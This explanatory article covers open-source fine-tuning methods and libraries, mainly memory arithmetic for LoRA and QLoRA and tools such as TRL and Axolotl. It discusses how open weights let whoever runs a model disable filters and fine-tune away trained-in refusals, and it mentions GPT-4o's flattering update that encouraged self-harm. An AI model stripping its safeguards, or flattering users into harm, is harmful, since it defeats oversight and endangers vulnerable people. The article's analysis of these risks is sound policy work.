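# Open-source fine-tuning tools: how they spread AI capabilities and what they do to safeguards

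## Open weights, fine-tuning and the places where safeguards sit

Open-source fine-tuning tools are free software libraries for changing the behaviour of an AI model that someone else has trained. These libraries, along with public websites that store models for download, let a university group, a small company or a lone programmer adapt a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) without the budget of the laboratory that made it. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A hospital department in Germany adapted a much smaller model on a workstation in about two and a half days.

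Laboratories put protections into their models and around them, and many of those protections are designed on the assumption that the laboratory also runs the model. That assumption fails when people download a model and run it themselves. Cheap ways of adapting models therefore raise the question of what spreads and which protections still work. This question mattered less while downloadable models were weak. By July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot had released one that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In October closed models still held the top eight places on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, but the best downloadable ones trailed by only a few months, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of reporting in MIT Technology Review.

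### From a general model to a hospital's own

A hospital that wants a program to summarise its clinical notes might start from a language model with eight billion parameters. A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a learned number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The parameter count is in effect the number of weights. At two bytes each, eight billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. To answer a prompt, the computer passes the text through the layers, calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of a word, picks one and repeats. The model's knowledge of anatomy, its German and its tendency to refuse help with a nerve agent are all stored in the same set of weights, with no labels to show which weights do what.

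Pre-training produces the first usable version of that list. The developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the network. After each batch, a program measures how badly the model predicted the next fragment and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. If θ stands for all the weights together, L(θ) for the size of the error and η for a small step, each shift is in essence

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

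where ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the error grows fastest. Meta, the company behind the Llama models, spent 1.3 million GPU-hours on this for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, on a cluster of 16,384 specialised chips (GPUs).

A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training, meaning all the training after that initial pass, makes it a useful one. Developers show the model sample answers and use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Refusals mostly come from this stage. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models the company released for download, describes post-training that taught them to decline requests for illicit advice and to resist attempts to persuade them to comply.

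Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data to change its behaviour or skills, and anyone who holds the weights can do it. The update rule is the same as in the original training, but the hospital starts from Meta's θ instead of random numbers and supplies thousands of documents instead of a large part of the internet. This matters for safety because a stranger's fine-tuning changes the same weights in the same way as the developer's safety training, and happens after it.

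Hospitals have reason to fine-tune small models, which do badly at much clinical work as downloaded. *Small LLMs Fail Complex Hospital Tasks in Real-World Trial* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a test of six open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters at a Swiss hospital. The models worked on French-language records and had no training on the tasks. Llama 3.1 looked up facts with 99.81% accuracy, but the best score for summarising discharge letters was 0.169 out of 1. At spotting personal details that must be removed before a record is shared, the best of the six scored 0.34, against 0.94 for a model fine-tuned for that job.

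The closest real counterpart to the imagined hospital is the radiation oncology department of University Hospital Erlangen, in Germany. In *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, Hou, Bert and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned models there for case summaries, using 560 training examples, and then for full physician letters, using 14,479. On the summaries, fine-tuning raised the word overlap between a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's output and the doctors' own text from 0.161 to 0.352 out of 1, and the smaller but newer 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 did better still. The letter-writing run took about 58 hours. The paper lists two graphics cards in its methods and one in its discussion, but either way the run used less than a ten-thousandth of the GPU-hours Meta spent on pre-training. The job fit on a workstation because of two memory-saving techniques. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA)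 trains two small matrices beside each frozen large one, and quantisation stores weights with fewer bits.

The letters were useful but sometimes wrong. Five physicians scored a small sample of ten, giving an average of 3.4 out of 4 for practical benefit and 2.9 for correctness. In the lowest-scoring letter, the model wrote that a patient with rectal cancer had agreed to internal radiotherapy, and added dates for the procedure, when the patient had in fact declined it. Hou and colleagues conclude that a physician must check every letter.

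### What an open release contains

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines open-source AI more strictly. Its definition requires four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To provide these freedoms, a developer must release the weights, the full code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers can describe data they cannot lawfully or practically share instead of releasing it, so even an open-source model may come without its complete dataset.

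Most well-known releases fall short of this standard. Meta's Llama models have restrictive licences and come without training code, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes them as open-weight only. OpenAI's gpt-oss has a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, but also falls short because OpenAI did not publish the text it was trained on.

The distinction hardly matters for fine-tuning, since the hospital needs only the weights. But without the data and the development history, it cannot check whether the training text included the cases it uses for testing, or whether someone planted an unwanted behaviour. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports a warning that organisations should be cautious about adopting models whose origins they cannot fully examine.

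Hospitals also choose who runs the model. *Sheba Medical Center Partners with OpenAI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the Israeli hospital signed up for OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare, an arrangement in which OpenAI keeps the model and the hospital uses it as a service. A hospital can instead self-host, which means running a model on hardware it controls. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that self-hosted Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model about thirty times the size of the Erlangen model. It looks up patient data and medical documents before it answers. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it, and summarising was among the most common tasks in the pilot. A hospital that can afford hardware on that scale may have less need to fine-tune.

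Users can host open-weight models themselves, but they don't have to. Moonshot, for example, sells access to its models through its own service. Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them on the developer's servers while keeping the weights to themselves.

Hospitals usually self-host models for privacy. Hou and colleagues object that OpenAI kept ChatGPT conversations for 30 days even for users who had switched off their history. OpenAI said it did this to monitor for misuse. A hospital that runs a model in-house avoids the retention but also loses the monitoring.

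### The chain from base model to deployment

Fine-tuning starts with a base model, which here means any model that someone adapts, though engineers also use the term more narrowly for a model fresh from pre-training. A training method such as LoRA determines which of the model's numbers change and how, and a software library lets developers apply that method with a few lines of code. Developers get the base model from a model hub, a website that stores, labels and serves models for download, and can upload the fine-tuned model there for others to use. The fine-tuned model is a derivative, a term that also covers models made by merging, compressing or converting others. The last step is deployment, when somebody puts the model to work.

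Medical researchers now build fine-tuned models from standard parts. For *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures*, a team took models of three to four billion parameters from Hugging Face and trained them by LoRA with two of the company's libraries, Transformers and PEFT. The team also tried MediPhi-Instruct, a clinical derivative of a Microsoft model, so a group can start from a model that another group has already adapted. The trained part is often small. *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, a study of triage in children's emergency care, reports about 83 million trainable parameters for a base model of eight billion, or roughly 1%. When these extra weights are stored separately, they are called an adapter, a small file that changes a base model when loaded with it.

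Fine-tuned weights can carry details from their training data as well as skills. The Erlangen model reproduced the name of the clinic's director, which was not in its input. It also copied one doctor's habit of reporting that patients wanted time to think whenever the notes said "recommended" instead of "planned" treatment. It learned both from training letters that still contained private details. Hou and colleagues warn that someone might be able to extract patient information from the weights, which is a strong reason for a hospital not to upload them.

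Deployment combines a model with other components to make a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and content filters. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems that use gpt-oss.

### Three places for a safeguard

Suppose someone with a login at the hospital asks the summarising model for help growing a dangerous pathogen. The model might refuse because its developer trained it to. This is a trained-in safeguard, and it sits in the weights. Software around the model might instead stop the exchange, using a filter or a guard model, which is a separate model that classifies prompts or answers as allowed or not. Access rules might also bar the person from having an account, or require its removal afterwards. Filters, monitors and account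 rules are deployment-time safeguards, which work only while whoever serves the model keeps them switched on.

Companies that serve their own models use all of these together. *Media Monitor* reports that Anthropic automatically screens queries for signs of hacking or biological-weapons work and can close accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI also require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Self-hosting changes who controls each safeguard.

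| Where the safeguard sits | When the developer serves the model | When the hospital self-hosts |
|---|---|---|
| In the weights (refusals) | The developer can retrain or roll back the model for every user at once. Customers can alter it only if the developer offers fine-tuning. | The hospital can strengthen, weaken or remove refusals by fine-tuning. The developer can publish a new version but cannot replace existing copies. |
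| In the software around the model (filters, guard models, monitors) | The developer installs and adjusts it. Customers can add their own layer on top. | The hospital decides whether it exists at all. |
| In the rules on access (registration, logins, bans) | The developer chooses who may have an account and can close it. | The hospital controls its own staff's logins. Nobody can take the weights back from the hospital. |

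Two OpenAI releases illustrate the top row. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss, which OpenAI cannot roll back in the same way. A developer can still control the timing of a release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, gave that model to vetted security partners first, then opened access through its own service, and published the weights last. Once the weights were public, the access rules no longer bound anyone with a copy.

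The developer's column in the table somewhat overstates the safeguards, because Tse and colleagues note that customers have used fine-tuning services to override the refusals of closed models as well. The hospital's column also needs qualifying. In *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, the UK AI Security Institute judges system-level safeguards, access safeguards and the rapid repair of flaws "largely infeasible" once weights are public. That is true of safeguards meant to restrain whoever runs the model, but a hospital that wants safeguards can install a guard model, keep logs and limit logins much as OpenAI would. The risk is that the hospital leaves them out, because the download does not include OpenAI's or Meta's filters. OpenAI warns that some businesses will have to rebuild such protections themselves.

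Someone who downloads the same model to misuse it is not subject to any access rule and can disable any filter that comes with it, a step that Casper and colleagues call trivial. Only the protections in the weights still apply, which is why Tse and colleagues say the remaining risk of an open release depends largely on whether safety training survives further training. The person does not need to know how to fine-tune, because a skilled team can remove the refusals once and publish the derivative for others to download.

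## How low-rank and quantised training reduce the memory needed

The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB of memory, which a good gaming card can hold. Retraining all of them takes about 128 GB. The Erlangen run used two techniques that reduce this requirement. LoRA lowers it to about 17 GB, and QLoRA, which applies LoRA on top of quantised weights, lowers it to about 5 GB. These figures come from counting the bytes each method stores per weight.

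### Where 128 gigabytes go

To apply the update rule θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), a computer needs each weight and its gradient. Most developers use a refinement of the rule called Adam, which also keeps two running averages per weight, one of recent gradients (the momentum) and one of their squares (the variance). The momentum smooths out differences between batches of text, and the variance lets Adam take smaller steps for weights whose gradients are large or erratic. Engineers call these averages the optimiser state.

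Precision adds to the bill. GPUs multiply 16-bit numbers much faster than 32-bit ones, so training programs do the heavy arithmetic in 16 bits. A single update is often so small that rounding to 16 bits would erase it, however, so the program also keeps a 32-bit copy of every weight and applies the updates there. For this arrangement, called mixed precision, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted the bytes per parameter:

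2 (16-bit weight) + 2 (16-bit gradient) + 4 (32-bit weight) + 4 (momentum) + 4 (variance) = 16

At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters needs 128 GB of memory, eight times the size of the download. Rajbhandari and colleagues gave the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its weights take up only 3 GB, but it could not be trained on a 32 GB card with the standard software of the time.

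The 24 GB that GPT-2 needs for weights, gradients and optimiser state would have fitted on that card, but activations took the total over the limit. Activations are the intermediate results that each layer calculates, and the program keeps them because it needs them to work out the gradients. With 32 texts of about a thousand word fragments each, GPT-2's activations came to about 60 GB. Checkpointing stores only some of them and recalculates the rest when needed, which reduces this to about 8 GB but takes a third more computation. The totals below leave activations out because they depend on the length and number of texts as well as on the model, so a real run always needs more memory.

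A large organisation can meet the 128 GB requirement without any new method by splitting the training state across many cards. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a 7-billion-parameter model needs 112 GB in total, or 14 GB per card when split across eight, so LoRA matters most to people who have only one or two cards.

### Small matrices beside large ones

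Nearly all the weights of a language model sit in large matrices. Each matrix W₀ multiplies a list of numbers coming into a layer and produces the list going out. Full fine-tuning changes W₀ to W₀ + ΔW, and the change ΔW contains as many numbers as W₀ itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving W₀ alone and building the change from two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The user sets the rank, r, far below d and k. Training adjusts only A and B.

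In models of this class, W₀ commonly has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B hold 65,536 numbers each, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, or 128 times fewer. The product BA still has 4,096 rows and columns and can shift every weight in W₀, but those shifts can't vary as freely as they could in full training. A condenses the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16, and B computes all 4,096 outputs of the correction from those 16.

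Hu and colleagues start A with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model begins training exactly as it was downloaded. Starting both at zero would fail, because the gradient for each matrix is multiplied by the contents of the other, so neither would change. In the factor α/r, α is a constant that the user picks. Dividing by r keeps the early updates about the same size whatever the rank, so someone who changes the rank doesn't have to search for new training settings.

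Earlier research had suggested that pretrained models can adapt to a task by changing in only a few independent directions, so Hu and colleagues guessed that a low-rank change to each matrix would be enough. On GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model, they found that a rank of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried, compared with a full rank of 12,288.

After training, the user can either add (α/r)BA to W₀, which gives a derivative of the same size and speed as the base model, or keep A and B as a separate adapter. For GPT-3 at rank 4, with corrections to only two of the matrices in each layer, the adapter took up 35 MB, compared with 350 GB for the full model.

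### Adding up a whole model

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 32 layers, each with seven large matrices. Four are part of the attention mechanism, which relates different parts of a text to each other. The other three form a feed-forward block, which processes each position in the text separately and holds most of the layer's weights.

| Matrices in each layer | Dimensions | Trained numbers at rank 16 |
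|---|---|---|
| Attention: query and output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 131,072 each |
| Attention: key and value | 4,096 × 1,024 | 81,920 each |
| Feed-forward: gate, up and down | 4,096 × 14,336 | 294,912 each |

These add up to 1,310,720 parameters per layer and 41.9 million for the model, about half of one per cent of its weights. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives 0.70 billion for the near-identical Llama 3.1 at rank 256, which scales down to about 44 million at rank 16. This figure is higher because it includes an adapter on the model's output layer. Doubling the rank from 16 to 32 raises the 41.9 million to 84 million, close to the 83 million in the study of children's emergency triage.

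Each trained number still takes 16 bytes, so 42 million of them need about 0.7 GB. The frozen weights have no gradients, running averages or 32-bit copy, so they take only 2 bytes each. That adds 16 GB, for a total of 16.7 GB. A higher rank takes more memory, and at rank 256 the trained part alone would need almost 11 GB.

Measured savings can be much smaller than those calculated above. Biderman and colleagues trained on a server with eight 80 GB cards, using software that already divided the training state among the cards. LoRA cut peak memory on each card by about 40% with small batches but only about 15% with larger ones, because activations then took up most of the memory.

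The effect on speed is mixed too. Full fine-tuning performs three large multiplications per matrix at each step, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. LoRA skips the one that calculates a gradient for W₀, and Thinking Machines put its total at slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning. But the small matrices add overhead, and Biderman and colleagues, using an unoptimised public library, measured about 15% lower throughput than with full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues had reported a 25% speed-up on GPT-3.

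### Four bits for the frozen weights

With LoRA, most of the memory still goes to frozen weights, which the program reads but never changes. They take up 16 GB of the 16.7 GB. Frozen weights also account for what remained when Hu and colleagues cut GPT-3's training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, which is the size of the model's weights at 2 bytes each. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduced this memory by storing each frozen weight in 4 bits instead of 16.

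Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the method has to choose them well. It first divides each matrix into blocks of 64 weights and scales each block by its largest absolute value, so that every weight falls between −1 and 1. It then rounds each scaled weight to the nearest of 16 fixed levels and stores that level's number. For example, if the largest weight in a block is 0.08, a weight of 0.02 is scaled to 0.25. The nearest level is 0.246, and multiplying it by 0.08 recovers 0.0197. An unusually large weight pushes the other scaled weights in its block towards zero, so the blocks are kept small to limit the resulting loss of precision to at most 63 other weights.

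The paper's main invention is the spacing of the levels. Trained weights cluster around zero in roughly a bell curve, so even spacing would waste most of the levels on values that rarely occur. The NormalFloat format (NF4) places its levels closer together near zero, so that each should represent about the same number of weights. Dettmers and colleagues compared formats by compressing models of up to 13 billion parameters and measuring perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Evenly spaced 4-bit integers gave 34.3, the better of two ordinary 4-bit floating-point formats gave 29.5, and NF4 gave 27.4.

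Each block also needs its scaling constant, the 0.08 in the example. At 32 bits for every 64 weights, the constants add half a bit per weight, which is 0.5 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model. Double quantisation compresses the constants as well. It stores them in 8 bits, in groups of 256 that share one 32-bit constant, and the overhead falls to

8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) ≈ 0.127 bits per weight

or about 0.13 GB.

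The GPU cannot usefully multiply with 4-bit codes in this scheme, so the program expands each matrix to 16 bits when the calculation reaches it. It then multiplies and adds the adapter's contribution, which stays in 16 bits throughout. Gradients flow back through the expanded matrix to the adapters in earlier layers, but only the adapters change. Because the adapters are trained with the compressed model rather than the original, they can learn to compensate for some of the rounding error in the frozen weights.

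The last component, the paged optimiser, handles spikes in memory use. A batch with an unusually long document can push activations past the card's limit and crash the run. When the card is about to run out of memory, the software moves the optimiser state into the computer's ordinary memory and brings it back for the next update. The total memory needed stays the same, but the card no longer needs room for the worst case. Dettmers and colleagues saw no slowdown on a 65-billion-parameter model with batches of 16, though they did not work out when paging would start to slow training.

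For the 8-billion-parameter model the three methods compare as follows, before activations:

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | QLoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | 8 billion | 42 million | 42 million |
| Frozen weights | none | 16 GB | 4.1 GB |
| Trained weights, gradients and optimiser state | 128 GB | 0.7 GB | 0.7 GB |
| Total | 128 GB | 16.7 GB | 4.8 GB |

The last column is somewhat optimistic. Dettmers and colleagues measured 5.0 GB for the compressed base of a 7-billion-parameter Llama, while half a byte per weight would give 3.5 GB. Even so, *Training Platforms & Tools*, an online course text, lists a 16 GB card as enough for QLoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model, and the software company Red Hat advertises the same job on a 24 GB card. Dettmers and colleagues also cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB to under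 48 GB, which fits on one professional card. Their starting figure works out at 12 bytes per parameter, and at 16 bytes it would have been over 1,000 GB.

Compression on this scale seems to reduce accuracy very little. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models of 7 to 65 billion parameters and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The average score was 53.1% with NF4 and 53.0% with ordinary 16-bit LoRA. *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026) also reports no loss from 4-bit training. But Dettmers and colleagues compared QLoRA with full fine-tuning only on models of up to 3 billion parameters, because full fine-tuning of models above about 11 billion needed more than one server. For larger models they showed that QLoRA matches LoRA, but not whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning.

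### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Biderman and colleagues gave the best-known negative answer. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on programming and on mathematics, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks of 16, 64 and 256. For each subject, they tried continuing the original pre-training on code or mathematical web pages, with up to 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and they tried training on question-and-answer pairs, as most fine-tuning does. They tuned the learning rate, the step size η, separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning, then measured the share of test problems that each model solved.

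| Training of Llama 2 7B | LoRA at rank 256, best score | Full fine-tuning, best score |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, continued pre-training | 0.224 | 0.263 |
| Mathematics, continued pre-training | 0.203 | 0.293 |
| Programming, question-and-answer pairs | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| Mathematics, question-and-answer pairs | 0.634 | 0.642 |

LoRA fell clearly behind full fine-tuning in continued pre-training. It kept up when trained on question-and-answer pairs, but only because the rank was very high. At a more usual rank of 16, the programming model solved 36% of problems after four passes through the data, compared with 47% for full fine-tuning. After training on a broad mixture of chat and other tasks, even low-rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality.

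Thinking Machines reached a more favourable conclusion in 2025, after testing newer Llama and Qwen models at ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning, step for step, provided that users applied it to all the large matrices and the adapter had enough capacity for the data. Hu and colleagues had begun the practice of adapting only the attention matrices, which Dettmers and colleagues found fell short on larger models. Thinking Machines showed that this was not because too few parameters were trained. A rank-256 adapter on attention alone did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward matrices, although the two were about the same size.

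The capacity condition can be checked with rough arithmetic. Thinking Machines cite earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and estimate that memorising ordinary training text takes at most about 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter for Llama 2 7B has about 640 million trained parameters, enough to store about 1.3 billion bits. Twenty billion tokens of code could exceed that capacity many times over, which is consistent with the poor results in continued pre-training. The estimate fits the results on the programming questions less well. These totalled only 73 million tokens, which a rank-64 adapter should have held easily, yet it still performed worse than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines acknowledge that they cannot yet predict accurately where LoRA will fall behind. They also measured how well models predicted text, while Biderman and colleagues counted working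 programs, and two models can be close on the first measure but further apart on the second.

For reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines found that an adapter of rank 1 did as well as full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. They explain this by the very small amount of information in a reward. When the scoring procedure marks a long answer simply right or wrong, the model receives about one bit. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each supplies about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million trained numbers to store them in. In a larger run on harder problems, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning progressed almost identically, and with both methods the models began to check their own work and backtrack.

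A hospital's letters make a small enough dataset for low-rank training to match full fine-tuning. The AI infrastructure company Baseten (2025) trained models to write up clinical consultations and found that ranks of 8 and above performed as well as full fine-tuning with up to 30,000 examples, about twice as many as the Erlangen department used for its letters. Ranks 1 and 4 began to do worse at that size.

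Research from 2026 suggests that small differences remain between LoRA and full fine-tuning, with each method doing better on some tasks. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that LoRA trails by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples, when both methods use the same training procedure and researchers repeat each run 10 to 20 times. In *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) carefully tuned both methods on three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning scored at least 4 points higher at overwriting stored facts with invented ones. LoRA at rank 128 scored 2 to 4 points higher on medical exam questions, and the two methods scored within a point of each other at turning questions into database queries. These models are small, and most of the scores come from single runs.

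Tang and colleagues also tested a common explanation for LoRA's shortfalls, that it cannot reproduce the complicated changes full fine-tuning makes. Biderman and colleagues had suggested this after finding that those changes have ranks 10 to 100 times those of a typical adapter. Tang and colleagues took fully fine-tuned models and replaced the change in each matrix with its closest rank-128 approximation. This discarded roughly half of the change, by squared size, but lowered scores by only 1.4 to 4.9 points. Much of the change full fine-tuning makes to the weights apparently contributes little to the task. The facts task lost the most points even though its changes were the easiest to compress, so complexity alone cannot explain where LoRA falls behind.

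LoRA fairly consistently does less damage to a model's other skills than full fine-tuning does. In Biderman and colleagues' programming runs, the rank-256 adapter and full fine-tuning reached the same peak score on code. At that point the LoRA model scored 0.631 on unrelated tests of common sense and school science, compared with 0.446 for the fully fine-tuned model. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) confirmed that LoRA models forget less even when they fit the new task equally well, but found that the advantage reverses at high learning rates. LoRA also doesn't prevent forgetting altogether. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a model trained with ordinary LoRA still lost a substantial part of its earlier performance, and adding a penalty on certain changes recovered about 4 points.

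### The limit at frontier scale

Memory requirements also limit who can adapt the largest open-weight models. Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) reports a model with 744 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per parameter would take about 11.9 TB, or 149 cards of 80 GB. At 4 bits, the frozen weights still take 372 GB, more than fifteen 24 GB cards can hold.

GLM-5 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 feed-forward blocks, called experts, and send each token through only eight of them plus one that all tokens share. About 40 billion parameters are therefore active for each token. This saves computation but little memory, because the next token may need different experts, so the card has to keep them all in memory.

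The experts also make the adapter bigger. Putting a rank-16 adapter on every expert in GLM-5 would mean training about 7.5 billion numbers, which would need about 120 GB at 16 bytes each. For a smaller mixture-of-experts model, Thinking Machines divided the rank by the number of active experts. Doing the same here gives rank 2 and reduces the 120 GB to 15 GB. The frozen weights and adapter would then take just under 390 GB, leaving about 250 GB for activations on a server with eight 80 GB cards. QLoRA therefore reduces the job from about nineteen such servers to one, which a company or a well-funded university group can rent, though GLM-5 is still too large for a hospital workstation.

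Stronger compression could lower the memory requirement further. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives a minimum of 217 GB for a later model in the series. 吕 (2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, puts that model at 753 billion parameters, so 217 GB allows little more than 2 bits per weight. Dettmers and colleagues tested training only down to 4 bits and left open how much lower it could go.

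Meanwhile, the largest models are growing. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had 1.04 trillion parameters in 2025, according to a comparison in *GLM-4.5* (2025), and Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to Yicai's article. At 4 bits per parameter, K3's weights alone take 1.4 TB, which requires eighteen 80 GB cards before counting the extra memory used in training.

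## What the libraries automate and what a fine-tune costs

A hospital with enough memory for an 8-billion-parameter model still needs a program that reads its notes, calculates the updates and saves the result. The quick-start example for *TRL*, a free library from Hugging Face, does this in five statements that import two tools, name a dataset and a model, and start the training. People who don't program can type a single command instead. Those five statements rely on several other libraries, each of which replaces code the hospital would otherwise have to write.

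### From clinical notes to a saved adapter

The hospital starts with Transformers, also from Hugging Face. Every model family arranges its layers a little differently, and Transformers contains the code for each arrangement, so the hospital only has to give the model's name. The library downloads the weights, builds the matching network and loads the tokenizer, a program that cuts text into fragments and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. The hospital has to use the developer's tokenizer because the model learned what each number stands for during pre-training, and a different numbering would turn every note into nonsense.

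PEFT then freezes the downloaded weights and attaches the LoRA adapter. Without PEFT, the hospital would have to edit the network's code. PEFT also works with quantised weights, so the hospital can use QLoRA if memory is short.

A chat model needs every conversation in a fixed layout, with markers that show where the user's message ends and the answer begins. TRL puts each note and its summary into that layout, groups the examples into batches, applies the update rule to each batch and logs the model's error. Mistakes in the layout can damage a model without stopping the run. LLaMA-Factory is a fine-tuning tool with a graphical interface, and its developers remind users to keep the same layout for training and for later use.

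Unsloth is an optional add-on that speeds up the arithmetic. A GPU runs short programs called kernels, and with standard kernels it often writes an intermediate result to memory only to read it back for the next step. Unsloth's hand-written kernels combine such steps. EVAL's *Fine-Tuning in 2026* (2026), an unsigned newsletter, credits Unsloth with training 2 to 5 times faster than Hugging Face's standard code and using 35% less memory. It also repeats a claim that Unsloth trains mixture-of-experts models at 12 times the speed. The newsletter describes no tests of its own, and some of its version numbers for other tools are wrong.

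The closest thing to an independent measurement comes from LLaMA-Factory's developers, who built Unsloth into their own product. In December 2023 they measured LoRA training with Unsloth at 1.7 times the normal speed. The following April they compared it on long texts with FlashAttention-2, a competing set of fast kernels, and Unsloth ran 1.17 times as fast with half the memory. Unsloth has changed a great deal since those tests, but a hospital would still be wise to plan on a speedup nearer 1.7 times than 5. At 1.7 times the speed, the Erlangen department's 58-hour run would have taken about 34 hours.

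DeepSpeed and FSDP split the training state among several GPUs, using a method Rajbhandari and colleagues described in *ZeRO*. Each GPU fetches the missing parts of a matrix from the others just before it needs them. A programmer doing this by hand would have to schedule every exchange so that no GPU sat idle, whereas TRL users change a settings file and the launch command. A LoRA run on an 8-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU and needs neither tool, but larger models need one of them. Since March 2024, LLaMA-Factory has supported combining FSDP with QLoRA to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on two 24 GB GPUs.

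After training, one more line of code either saves the adapter or merges it into the base model and saves the full model. The hospital can keep the file or upload it to a model hub.

Two tools built on these libraries save the user from writing even the short program. Axolotl runs from a configuration file, a text file that lists the model, the data, the training method and the settings. The same file controls every stage from preparing the data to running the finished model, so a second hospital could repeat the job by copying the file and substituting its own notes. Since September 2026, Axolotl has also been able to convert the finished model for llama.cpp and Ollama, two programs that run models on ordinary computers. LLaMA-Factory offers a web page with forms and buttons, and works with more than 100 models. Its makers say it supported Qwen3 on the day of that model's release and Llama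 3 a day after its release.

Much of this software depends on TRL. According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the developers of Unsloth and Axolotl had built directly on TRL's trainers, so a renamed setting in TRL could break both tools. TRL had 3 million downloads a month by then. With version 1.0, released on 31 March, Hugging Face promised to keep a core of established methods stable and moved newer ones into an experimental area that can change without notice.

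Maintenance varies across the libraries. TRL had reached version 1.14 by September, when *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) described its new features. Axolotl added features or models in nearly every month of 2026 and published version 0.21.1 in October. LLaMA-Factory's releases had slowed by March. When Hugging Face compared the main libraries that month, the latest one was three months old, although developers had changed the code the day before. Another library, torchtune, had gone eleven months without a release but still drew about 371,000 downloads a month.

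The people who maintain these tools can see very little of what others do with them. Anyone may copy and alter TRL and Axolotl under the Apache 2.0 licence, and both run on the user's own machine. Hugging Face acknowledges that most uses of TRL are private and hard to count. By default, Axolotl sends its developers system details, model types and error rates, but no training data, and users can turn this off with one setting. This privacy is as useful to someone training a model for a purpose the model's developer forbids as it is to a hospital with confidential records.

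### Learning from examples, preferences and rewards

TRL implements more than 75 training methods. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, sorts such methods into three groups by whether the trainer has to supply example answers, comparisons between answers, or a way of checking answers.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the hospital supplies notes paired with the summaries physicians wrote. The model learns to predict each summary one fragment at a time, with the same measure of error as in pre-training. The Erlangen department trained its models this way. SFT teaches a model to imitate its examples, including their flaws, such as the doctor's habit that the Erlangen model copied.

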